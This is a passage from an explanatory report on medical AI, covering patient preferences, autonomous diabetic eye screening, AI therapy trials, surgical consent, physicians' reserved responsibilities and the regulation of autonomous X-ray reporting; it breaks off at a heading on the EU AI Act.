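These averages hide a deep split, which shows up when the model predicts a particular choice. If two programs differ in appeal by *d*, the share of people who choose the more appealing one is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose a program offered women either AI alone with a result in two days or two specialists with a result in 14 days, with everything else equal. Pearce and colleagues sorted people into three groups with similar preferences, and their estimates for the two largest give these predictions:

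| Group | Share of the sample | Days faster to make up for AI alone | Would choose AI alone in two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 39 | 31% |
| "Accuracy above all" | 40% | About 2 | 60% |
| "AI averse" | 42% | About 106 | 7% |

For the first group, the loss from AI alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. Hardly anyone holds the average view that getting a result 39 days sooner makes AI alone acceptable. The remaining 18% disliked every role for AI, but the model's estimates for them are erratic and imply that they preferred less accurate AI.

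Across health care, people usually care most about how well the AI works. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public, covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness, such as accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. In Denmark and Singapore, the public cared most about who was responsible for the decision.

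Some experiments estimated how much people would pay to keep a clinician involved. Australians would pay about US$79 to have AI assist with radiotherapy rather than act autonomously, and Chinese tuberculosis patients would pay about US$3.25 more for care from an AI and a physician than from an AI alone. The amounts come from different countries and services, so they don't show that Australians value a clinician more than Chinese patients do.

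### What people do

Hypothetical choices have no consequences, and none of the 28 experiments checked whether people would choose the same way in real life. Pearce and colleagues predicted that introducing AI in ways people disliked could cut screening attendance by up to 22%. That figure comes from comparing an AI more accurate than 62% of radiologists (a 2019 estimate) with one more accurate than all of them, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding today's AI to today's program. The more relevant prediction was that attendance would fall by 5.3% if AI replaced one radiologist instead of advising two.

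Refusals in real programs have been rare. In Aberdeen, only about 0.5% of women opted out, whereas 12% of the Australians said they would not take part in any of the AI programs they were shown. The comparison overstates acceptance of AI, because the Aberdeen women kept both of their human readers. A trial of AI eye exams for young people with diabetes is a better test, because no eye doctor looked at the photographs before the patient got a result. Only 6 of the 170 eligible patients declined.

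People may accept AI more easily in practice than in surveys because a clinic offers it as the normal arrangement, while a survey invites them to imagine alternatives. Familiarity may also help. In the American survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, although they may have tried it because they already liked AI.

Some patients also consult AI on their own. In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Rajiva Gupta, a physician in Gurgaon, India, describes a patient who goes home and asks an AI whether the diagnosis is right and the medicines are necessary. This is closer to the Australian groups' wish for information than to a wish for AI to decide, because the patient still has a doctor and makes the choice. But it does mean that some patients who would reject an AI's decision already use AI to question their doctor's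 decisions.

### Why people resist

People often doubt that an AI can take account of them as individuals, a concern that Longoni and colleagues named *uniqueness neglect* in 2019. Wheeler and colleagues cite the Longoni team's finding that this concern is one reason people resist medical AI. A patient can believe that an AI is right for 95 people in 100 and still think she is one of the other five.

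Doctors sometimes have information about a patient that an AI lacks. In the Danish screening program, radiologists found cancers in scans that the AI had rated low-risk, with the help of earlier mammograms that it couldn't see. But patients may also feel that an AI takes account of their individual case if it uses more of their records than a hurried doctor would read. A clinic can help by telling patients which facts about them the AI has used and which it hasn't. In one of the Chinese experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, people would pay more for results specific to their symptoms than for any other feature.

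Others distrust the motives behind the AI. A participant in the Australian groups wondered whether an AI owned by a company like Amazon would recommend products that made the company money. Public ownership or strict rules about commercial influence might address this worry, but better accuracy figures don't. Participants also doubted that developers had people like them in mind, and one asked how an AI would treat "a Sudanese woman or a Muslim girl or a Buddhist boy". Developers can help address this doubt by testing the AI on each group and publishing the results.

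The Danish and Singaporean concern about responsibility is separate, since a patient can trust an AI's accuracy and still want someone to answer for its mistakes. A clinic can meet this concern without assigning a doctor to every case. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the company that makes the first autonomous eye-screening AI accepts liability for it by contract.

Some people want another person there. One participant in the Australian groups had phoned a doctor for the first time during a COVID lockdown, feeling exhausted, and ended up in tears. The participant thought AI could never replace the "personal touch, even through a phone". Frost and colleagues conclude that making AI seem more empathetic would not persuade such people to give up their doctors. In a South Korean choice experiment, people would pay US$2.31 more a month for a mental health chatbot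 with facial expressions and empathetic replies, but a person was not one of the options.

How much human contact matters depends on the task. Most women never meet the radiologist who reads their mammogram, so they lose no conversation if AI replaces that radiologist. Patients who seek emotional support come largely for the conversation, which probably explains why emotional support ranked last in the American survey. Whether some tasks need a person even when patients don't mind an AI is a separate question.

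### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. About half of them don't see an eye doctor every year, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official said in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018).

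That device, IDx-DR, now goes by the name LumineticsCore and is the AI from the Bangladesh trial. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how it works:

1. A member of the clinic's staff, who needs about four hours of training, takes four photographs of the patient's retinas.
2. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough. If not, the operator tries again, if necessary after giving drops that widen the pupils.
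3. Other algorithms look for signs of damage, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a final one combines their findings.
4. The system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No clinician has to look at the photographs.

The trial enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care sites and compared the AI's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the AI detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set beforehand. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorized the AI for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.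 It was the first AI in any field of medicine the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation.

The system tests only for diabetic eye disease. In the trial it did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with a possible sign of macular degeneration, which an eye doctor might have noticed. But eye doctors aren't clearly better at finding diabetic damage. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when measured against the same expert standard.

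The trial with few refusals, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a children's diabetes center to either an on-the-spot exam with this AI or a referral to an eye doctor plus a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

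Much of the difference probably comes from convenience. Patients in the AI group had the exam at a visit they were already making, while the others had to arrange another one. A photograph taken on the spot and sent to a human reader might have done nearly as well, but the trial didn't test that. The FDA had not authorized the AI system for patients this young, and several of the researchers have ties to its maker.

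The AI flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the 22% is a share of the whole group, not only of patients with a worrying result. The comparable figure for the AI group is 16 of 81 patients, or about 20%. So the AI hardly changed how many patients saw a specialist, but it changed which ones did. None of the 18 who went in the referral group had the disease. A retina specialist's review of the photographs implies that about 10 of the 25 patients flagged by the AI had it and 15 were false alarms.

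Nine of the flagged patients never went for follow-up care, so the exam did little for them. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that in Rwanda, 99.5% of 827 people were satisfied with AI eye screening, but only 53% of those referred went to their appointment. The next table shows how much attendance matters for 100 people who have the disease, using the AI's 87% sensitivity and generously assuming that eye doctors miss nothing.

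| What happens | Cases found | Patients who see a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the AI exam and 64% of those flagged attend, as in the youth trial | 87 | 56 |
| Everyone has the AI exam and 53% of those flagged attend, as in Rwanda | 87 | 46 |
| Half go straight to an eye doctor, as among Americans with diabetes | 50 | 50 |
| 22% go straight to an eye doctor, as in the trial's referral group | 22 | 22 |

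The AI exam is far better where few people would otherwise see an eye doctor and about equal where half would. Real programs show a similar pattern. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies, including the youth trial, and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening. Attendance rose by 37 to 42 percentage points where clinics had been referring everyone to an eye doctor and about a fifth went. It rose by 12 to 24 points where people had already been grading the photographs.

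Leigh and colleagues consider this evidence weak, because the studies differed greatly and some clinics also phoned or texted patients. In a Rwandan trial, telling patients the AI's result immediately, rather than a human grader's result days later, raised attendance from 40% to 52%. A clinic with its own human grader could also give immediate results.

Few people have had the chance to choose this exam. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its system, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that less than 5% of American patients with diabetes had any AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023. The low rate probably has more to do with whether clinics offer the screening than with patients refusing it.

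### Economy class or no care

Wachter's "economy class" was a prediction about the quality of AI-only care, but it also raises a question of justice, since health care would have two tiers if wealthier patients saw a doctor and poorer ones got a machine. Gupta argues that India must avoid "AI-only care for those unable to afford a doctor". He notes that the World Health Organization has warned against overestimating technology at the expense of safety and usefulness, and that systems tested elsewhere may not suit Indian patients.

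Where no doctor is available, withholding the AI doesn't provide one. An Australian who had moved back to a small country town told the discussion group that one doctor came once a week for three hours, and hoped AI could help. In the youth trial, 83% of the patients who had never had an eye exam were on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, compared with 37% of those who had. Much of the difference is explained by the patients without a previous exam having been diagnosed more recently, but this also means that an exam at the diabetes clinic reaches many poorer patients early. Refusing to offer the exam because no doctor is involved would leave them worse off without helping anyone else.

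This reply is strong when the alternative really is no care, but sometimes there are other options. A clinic with a camera could send the photographs to a human reader in another city. Where doctors are scarce, less highly trained staff can see patients with an AI's advice, as clinical officers do in Nairobi. A government that compares its AI service only with no care may overlook these options. The comparison can also go out of date, because a stopgap service gives officials a reason to stop recruiting doctors. None of the eye-screening studies lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

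A service can also create a lower tier of care by finding disease and not treating it. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) lists points where patients drop out, including poor images, late results, incomplete referrals and too few places for treatment, and notes that disadvantaged groups also face barriers of money, distance and poor digital access. A trial planned in *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) combines AI screening with patient education at American community health centers, and should help show whether poorer patients follow through with care.

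A fair test of an AI-only service for poor patients is whether its sponsors would accept it for themselves. The eye exam nearly passes, since a quarter of the patients in the trial's AI group came from families earning more than $100,000 a year and had the same exam as everyone else. A service would fail if a hospital used an AI with a high miss rate only in its free clinic, or if rich patients with a worrying result got treatment while poor ones got only a leaflet. If AI becomes clearly more accurate than doctors, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect, people who pay extra for a doctor's judgment will get human contact but possibly worse care.

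### How far should a preference bind?

A preference deserves more weight when the person understands the choice. Only 21% of the Australians in the choice experiment knew that two radiologists read each mammogram, so most were judging the loss of a second reader they hadn't known about. The discussion groups also showed that people's views shift as they learn more. These findings are a reason to explain the options plainly, including how often each one misses disease, but not to ignore what people say. The need for informed choice also rules out hiding the use of AI to keep attendance up. A woman who later learns that no one looked at her scan may stop coming, and she would have a fair complaint.

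Whatever the law provides, patients should have a right to ask for a person partly out of respect for them. They can already refuse a drug or ask for a second opinion, and they may care just as much whether a person or a machine judges their body. If some people would rather skip screening than accept an AI, offering a human reader also keeps them in the program, and even a less accurate reader will find more disease than no screening would.

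The strongest objection is that one patient's request for a human takes a clinician's time from other patients. How much time it takes depends on the task. If an AI replaced the second radiologist for 10,000 women and 5% of them asked for a human instead, the program would need 500 extra readings, a little over eight hours at a minute each. If every "AI averse" woman asked, the program would lose less than half (42%) of the reading time saved. In diabetic eye care, a request might take a whole appointment with a specialist, and the clinic is already short of those appointments.

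When that cost is small, as in mammography, the program should pay it, because charging patients would limit human readers to those who can afford them and bring back the two tiers. Where clinicians are scarce, a longer wait is fairer than a fee, because patients who can't afford a fee can still wait. The wait must be medically safe, and patients whom the AI can't assess should go ahead of those who simply prefer a person. In a town with a doctor for three hours a week, the right to see a person may mean little in practice. A health service shouldn't promise that right there, or delay an AI service until it can.

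Patients sometimes prefer the less accurate option. An adult may refuse a better test, just as she may refuse an operation, provided that someone has told her what she is giving up. For the eye exam, a clinician could explain that the AI finds about 87 of every 100 people with the disease, that eye doctors in older studies found between 33 and 73, and that an eye doctor can also spot glaucoma. A patient could still reasonably choose the doctor, especially if glaucoma runs in her family.

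Her preference counts for less when other people bear the consequences. A patient with undetected tuberculosis can infect a whole household, and a parent who refuses an accurate test for a child risks the child's sight. The right also doesn't entitle anyone to a check that falls below an acceptable standard. A hospital can decline to provide a reader who misses half of all cases, even if a patient asks for one.

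Respecting preferences also means respecting those of patients who prefer AI. In the Australian experiment, an estimated 60% of the "accuracy above all" group would choose AI alone in two days over two specialists in 14 days. If a clinician's review makes a good AI less accurate, as the JAMA essay argues, requiring that review in every case overrides these patients' preferences, just as compulsory AI overrides those of patients who want a clinician.

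A program that offers everyone a choice must still decide what happens to people who don't choose, and most people don't. The Aberdeen figures suggest that few would opt out of an AI if it were the default, and probably few would opt in if they had to ask for it. Adding up individual preferences can't settle what the default should be when the two largest groups want opposite things. Pearce and colleagues suggest citizens' juries as a better way to choose it. In these, members of the public hear evidence and argue until they reach a recommendation.

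## Are there health tasks a person should do however accurate the AI is?

Some people think a person should do certain health tasks even if an AI does them more accurately and the patient doesn't mind. They argue that some decisions have no correct answer, that some care consists of another person being there, or that someone must take responsibility for the outcome. These arguments have force, but they usually justify reserving only part of a task for a person. For example, an AI could easily arrange a chaplain's visit to a dying man, but it would be hard to hand over the conversation itself.

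### Decisions with no correct answer

In October 2026 the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman published a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes. They accept that AI can already match or outperform doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records. But they think that deciding what to do about a diagnosis is a different kind of problem. Spelled out, the argument is:

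1. Many treatment decisions trade one outcome against another, such as a longer life against fewer side effects.
2. The right trade depends on what the patient values, so no option is correct for everyone.
3. Accuracy measures how often an answer is correct, so high accuracy can't show that an AI makes these decisions well.
4. A clinician should therefore make them with the patient.

Suppose a chemotherapy drug adds three months of life on average but often leaves people with numb fingers. A woman who sews for a living may refuse it, while another who hopes to see a grandchild born may accept. An AI that recommends the drug to both because it lengthens survival has a built-in judgment about what matters. Some ethicists call this "computer paternalism".

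The example supports the first three steps, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A doctor's opinion about whether three months are worth numb fingers has no more authority than the software's. No option is correct for everyone, but one may be right for this woman, and a doctor can misjudge which one as easily as an AI can. So the patient should decide, with help from whoever is best at helping. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a philosophical article on medical AI, defends the related view that patients are "fellow workers" who help to interpret an AI's output. In most discussions, patients only state preferences or give consent.

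In the chemotherapy case, an AI could estimate the drug's effects for someone of the woman's age and health, explain them, and describe daily life with and without treatment. The argument is for leaving the choice to her, so it also counts against software that makes the choice for her by ranking the options. Parsons and Rodman add that real patients often differ from the people in clinical trials because of other illnesses or their social circumstances. That is a good reason to be careful with any recommendation, but better data could reduce the problem, so it isn't a reason to reserve the task for a person permanently.

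### When the patient can no longer decide

The decision is harder if the patient can't make it. In *advance care planning*, people record what treatment they would want if they later lost the ability to decide. If the record doesn't settle a question, a relative or another proxy usually has to speak for the patient. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built a prototype on GPT-4o to test whether an AI could do this, and asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train it as their own proxy.

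Each person told the AI what mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then chose whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. After each choice, the AI gave a recommendation with reasons, and the person told it what it had overlooked.

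The AI's recommendation matched the choice the participant had just made in 56 of the 75 decisions, or about 75%. In nine others it recommended the opposite, but the participant came to agree after reading its reasons, which brought total agreement to 65 decisions, or 86.7%. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases. The AI may therefore be no worse than a human proxy, though the figures come from different studies and 15 participants are very few.

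The nine reversals could mean that the AI helped people work out what they wanted, or that it persuaded them to change their minds. Someone who can still decide has time to reconsider, but a patient who has lost that ability can't correct the proxy. Preferences also change, and nine of the 15 participants revised at least one of theirs during a single session.

Some participants saw the AI as a tool for drawing out their wishes or practicing hard decisions. Both uses seem safe to give to an AI because the person stays in charge. Others wanted it to defend their wishes if their family disagreed, or to decide for them with a human's approval. The argument from values doesn't rule this out, because if an AI predicts a woman's wishes better than her daughter does, respect for her values favors listening to the AI. But someone still has to judge whether a wish she recorded years ago fits her situation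 now, and imagined scenarios can't show how well an AI would do that. It would be sensible for the AI to report what she said and what she would probably choose, and for a person to make that judgment. Four in ten participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to act for them, so for many people that person might be a stranger.

### Care that consists in someone being there

The argument from presence is about what care is, so it would hold even if an AI produced better results:

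1. Some care consists in another person attending to the patient, and not only in the information or relief the patient gets from it.
2. An AI isn't a person, so it can't provide this, however well it chooses its words.
3. Handing the task to an AI therefore removes part of the care.

If a man sends a machine to sit with a sick friend, most people would agree that he hasn't visited the friend, even if the machine is better company. By similar reasoning, a patient loses something when a machine replaces a clinician, but that loss may not outweigh faster help or better treatment. A clinician can also be in the room without attending to the patient.

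Telling someone that she has cancer is a clear example of a task a person should do. There seems to be no study of an AI doing this. An AI could help the doctor prepare, write a plain summary of what the doctor said, and answer questions the patient thinks of at night. The argument for a human doctor applies to the first conversation, because the doctor can see that the patient stopped listening at the word "cancer", wait, and come back to the treatment plan the next day.

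Doctors don't always do this well, though. Some patients get the news in a hurried phone call, and others read it in an online record before anyone calls. A hospital that gives its doctors five minutes for the conversation can't claim to protect human presence by keeping AI out. In a 2026 ethics paper, summarized by epocrates, the American College of Physicians says that the time AI saves should go to patients and that autonomous AI should be confined to rare, simple, low-risk decisions.

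Spiritual care is probably the strongest case for human presence, because much of the work consists of being with someone. In *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a two-round Delphi study, in which experts saw the group's first-round answers before answering again. Of the 83 people who completed both rounds, 61% worked in chaplaincy or spiritual care and 19% in theology or religious studies.

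Among the panelists, 95% agreed that AI can already help with administrative tasks such as scheduling, and 84% said the same of documentation. Only 42% thought it could help with direct conversations with patients or with rituals. They were more cautious about AI replacing a chaplain, and only 19% thought it could already run supportive spaces, such as peer groups or virtual prayer rooms, by itself. But the share who thought AI might one day take over some spiritual care tasks rose from 54% in the first round to 80% in the second.

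The panel agreed more about the limits on AI than about the reasons for them. For example, 87% said that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, but the panel reached no consensus that such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate. Many panelists evidently believed both that human presence gives spiritual care a depth AI can't replicate (95% agreed) and that such care should be judged by its benefit to the patient, whether or not the caregiver is human (60% agreed).

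A hospital could therefore let AI handle a chaplain's schedule and notes, and help identify patients who might want a visit. The argument for requiring a person applies to the visit and the ritual. For a believer, a ritual may require someone the religious community recognizes, however good the software is. The panel included no group of patients, so the study can't show how many patients would set the same limits on AI.

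### Therapy from an AI

Psychotherapy is a useful test of the argument from presence because researchers can measure whether patients get better. Many studies instead measure how good or empathetic an AI's replies seem to a reader. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes one such study by the company itself. Clinicians rated transcripts of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, without knowing who had conducted each session. About three-quarters of the AI sessions scored higher than 90% of the human sessions. Dolan's (2026) *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that chatbots in another study showed a great deal of empathy but struggled to fit CBT techniques to the individual.

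A high empathy score shows that the words sounded caring, not that anyone cared or that the patient recovered. Ratings also depend on what people know about the writer. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites a study in which readers rated human replies more highly once they learned that a person had written them, while their ratings of AI replies barely changed. Those readers seem to have valued a person taking the trouble to reply.

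Hlynsson and colleagues then tested whether this affects patients' recovery. They randomly assigned 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety to six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online CBT course and received written feedback on their exercises about once a week from either an AI or a human. The researchers told half of the people in these groups the true source of the feedback and misled the other half. All had agreed beforehand that they might be deceived. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list.

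Before the course, participants expected feedback from a human to be more credible than feedback from an AI. After it, neither the actual source of the feedback nor the source they believed it came from had detectably affected their symptoms or how well they felt they worked with whoever wrote to them. The average scores of the AI and human groups differed by about one point on a 68-point scale. But the trial didn't show that the AI was noninferior, because the confidence interval, which ran from 3.6 points in one direction to 5.9 in the other, extended past the 3.3-point margin. The trial stopped early, with little more than half of its planned 480 people.

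The trial also fell far short of testing whether AI can replace a therapist. Everyone who got feedback followed the same course, 10 of the 13 human therapists were students in their last semester of clinical training, and a licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out. The psychologist never changed a message, which suggests that the AI's drafts were good. This doesn't show that the review was unnecessary, because the trial excluded people at significant risk of suicide, so the reviewer may have seen very few dangerous messages.

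Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* describes an Israeli trial in which the AI dealt with people directly. Researchers assigned 995 distressed students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for three months. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the chatbot users finished 2.17 points better off than the group therapy patients and 2.15 better off than those who waited. Group therapy, with about twenty students per psychologist, did no more for anxiety than waiting did, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot would match a good therapist who sees one person at a time. The chatbot's advantage on depression was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

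Other results range from clear benefit to none:

- **Against a waiting list.** A generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorder risk more than waiting did, according to Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*.
- **For patients already in the queue.** In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, NHS patients waiting for therapy improved by 2.62 points on a depression scale with the chatbot Wysa and by 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part, and 30 dropped out.
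- **Against a human helper.** In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither the AI nor peer counselors clearly did better than no treatment in the main analysis. Among people who finished the course, the peer counselors did.
- **Around childbirth.** A chatbot brought no benefit for anxiety or depression during pregnancy and the period after birth, as Shroff (2026) reports in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

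These trials mostly tested structured help for people with mild or moderate problems. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that such trials often leave out severe and high-risk patients, and that a chatbot may respond badly to delusions or talk of self-harm. On this evidence, a clinic could hand over exercises, reminders and routine feedback to AI, and keep a person available for a crisis. The Kai platform already alerted staff when it detected a crisis. This division depends on what AI has been shown to do safely, so it could change with new evidence. Under the argument from presence, patients who want a relationship with a therapist should still be able to have it.

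Some patients may prefer to confide in a machine. Many of the Israeli students found it easier to talk to the chatbot because they didn't fear its judgment, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-терапевт в кармане*. Talking to a machine has the same advantage for someone too ashamed to describe his drinking to a doctor. This is a reason not to require a human for every sensitive conversation. But confiding in a machine can also be a first step toward telling a person, and clinics should make it easy for patients to then talk to someone.

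### Owning the outcome

Parsons and Rodman put most weight on accountability, by which they mean more than paying for harm. A developer or a hospital can pay, as insurance contracts already show. Their argument is about how someone makes a decision when its result is uncertain:

1. Someone must answer for a decision that exposes a patient to risk.
2. A clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.
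3. An AI can improve the information behind the decision but can't take ownership of what happens next.
4. The clinician should therefore keep the decision, and must actually reason about it.

The second step is partly a claim about how people behave, and having a stake in a decision can make it worse as well as better. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order needless tests, and one who wants to stay on good terms with a patient may put off saying that treatment has stopped working. If an AI with nothing to lose reliably gave better results, many patients would reasonably choose it.

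The argument for human accountability is strongest when a clinician departs from standard advice to suit a particular patient. Parsons and Rodman think such departures are often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation". They also hold that a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician still reasons about it and has a stake in its outcome, so the argument doesn't justify approving AI outputs unread.

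Consent for surgery shows what ownership adds. Before an operation, someone has to explain the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, check that the patient understands, and record the decision. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2024), in *Consent-GPT*, consider giving this work to a conversational AI. They note that surgeons routinely delegate much of it to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. An AI could talk to patients at home in the weeks before surgery and answer the same question repeatedly. It would make mistakes, but Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (2026), note that clinicians' explanations aren't always accurate or unbiased either. They propose matching human oversight to the system's risk.

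In a survey that Allen presented on a research poster, 80.6% of participants considered consent valid when a surgeon delegated the process to Consent-GPT, compared with 95.6% when the surgeon delegated it to a junior doctor. The difference was statistically significant, but most participants still didn't think a human had to take consent.

A lawsuit against a Pennsylvania surgeon named Toms gives a reason not to delegate consent. He left part of the consent process, including the form, to his physician's assistant, who failed to record which surgical approach the patient had chosen. The Consent-GPT paper, in a passage quoted on the health forum HIFA, argues that if a surgeon can't delegate consent to another qualified professional, delegating it to a language model is unlikely to be acceptable. That may be right legally. Software would probably have recorded the choice, but it couldn't have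 made sure that the surgeon knew the choice and agreed with it. An AI could do the explaining, checking and paperwork. The argument from ownership supports having the surgeon hold a short conversation to confirm what the patient wants and take responsibility for doing it.

### Who draws the line

The fullest statement of what doctors should keep is the American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework that the AMA published in August. It names five enduring responsibilities:

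- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgment
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- stewarding the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training future physicians

The first two match the arguments about presence, values and ownership. The AMA wants physicians to help patients through uncertainty, balance competing risks according to each patient's goals, and remain accountable. The other three are mostly about who runs the health system. They could be good ideas, but they don't show that a doctor must do any particular task for a patient.

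The AMA says its aim isn't to preserve every task physicians perform today, and the framework doesn't list tasks that AI may never do. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, went further, telling Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". On that view, doctors lose nothing essential by handing over the test. In October 2026 the AMA also published guidance on AI agents that perform clinical functions, including diagnosis. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. That principle suits a task with a measurable result, such as adjusting an insulin dose. It is harder to apply to the choice between longer life and fewer side effects, because there is no agreed result to measure.

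The AMA represents physicians, whose income and status depend partly on which tasks remain theirs. In May 2026 it held a working session with the Digital Medicine Society (2026) to articulate physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" and inform a scope of practice framework, which describes what physicians' work includes. The session therefore assumed that such responsibilities exist. The chaplains on the Delphi panel were also judging which parts of their own work a machine could do. Both groups' conclusions may still be right, and people who do a job often know best what would be lost. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with nothing at stake.

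The liability protections the AMA called for in November 2026 also cover physicians who decline to use an AI or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. This fits awkwardly with the AMA's argument that doctors must decide because they answer for the outcome. The AMA can reply that doctors who fear being sued for every disagreement with an AI aren't free to use the judgment patients need. That reply is fair if the protection covers only the disagreement itself and doctors remain liable for careless care.

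Under the framework, patients also define which outcomes, experiences and values matter in care that uses technology. A list of reserved tasks would be more convincing if patients had helped write it and clinicians had time to do those tasks properly.

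## What do laws and regulators allow an AI to do alone?

The law already determines who may do many health tasks. Regulators let some AIs complete one narrow task, such as the diabetic eye exam, without a clinician. In the United States, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board lets a fully autonomous AI practice medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. Between those two cases, what an AI may do alone depends on four sets of rules written by different authorities.

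| Layer | What it settles | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Device approval | Whether a company may sell the software for a stated use | The FDA in the US, certification bodies in the EU |
| Rules on who may practice | Whether the task needs a licensed or qualified person | American states, national law in Europe |
| Rules on automated decisions | Whether a decision about someone may take effect with no person involved | EU data protection law, state insurance laws |
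| Payment | Whether anyone pays when no clinician did the work | Medicare, national health services, private insurers |

### One X-ray reader, two answers

An AI can meet the requirements at one layer of regulation and fail those at the next. ChestLink, developed by Oxipit and now owned by the imaging company Sectra, writes the final report on some chest X-rays without a doctor. Its European certificate puts it in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes for medical devices. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes the certificate as the first for a fully autonomous AI in medical imaging.

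ChestLink reports an X-ray alone only if it is highly confident that the image is normal. It leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist, so it never diagnoses a disease by itself. Its maker, Oxipit, says it set this limit because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and because they know the patient's history while the software has only the image. The company estimates that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care show nothing abnormal, and that ChestLink can take over up to 30% of a department's daily X-rays. A hospital first runs it on old images to see what share it could handle, then has staff check its draft reports before letting it report alone.

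In England, AI can't evaluate X-rays alone because they use ionizing radiation, which has its own safety law. According to the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, only trained and qualified people can be responsible for evaluating an exposure, and AI may support their decision but not replace it. A certificate allowing a company to sell a device doesn't change who must evaluate the image.

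Oxipit's chief executive, Peter Corscadden, writes in *UKIO 2025 Reflections* (2025) that objections to an automated report seem to fade if a radiologist can sign it and the hospital has robust quality checks. He calls the signature "a small price to pay". But the rules make a person responsible for the evaluation, and a radiologist who signs without opening the image hasn't evaluated it. If she does open it, the AI has saved her little more than the typing. Corscadden makes a better argument from current practice, citing a 2024 survey in which a third of UK radiology departments, short of capacity, were leaving some studies without an ordinary radiologist's report.

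The English rule depends on the type of image rather than the danger of a mistake. DERM can discharge patients from the NHS skin cancer pathway because the radiation rules don't cover the ordinary photographs it analyzes, even though a missed melanoma can be as deadly as a missed lung tumor.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

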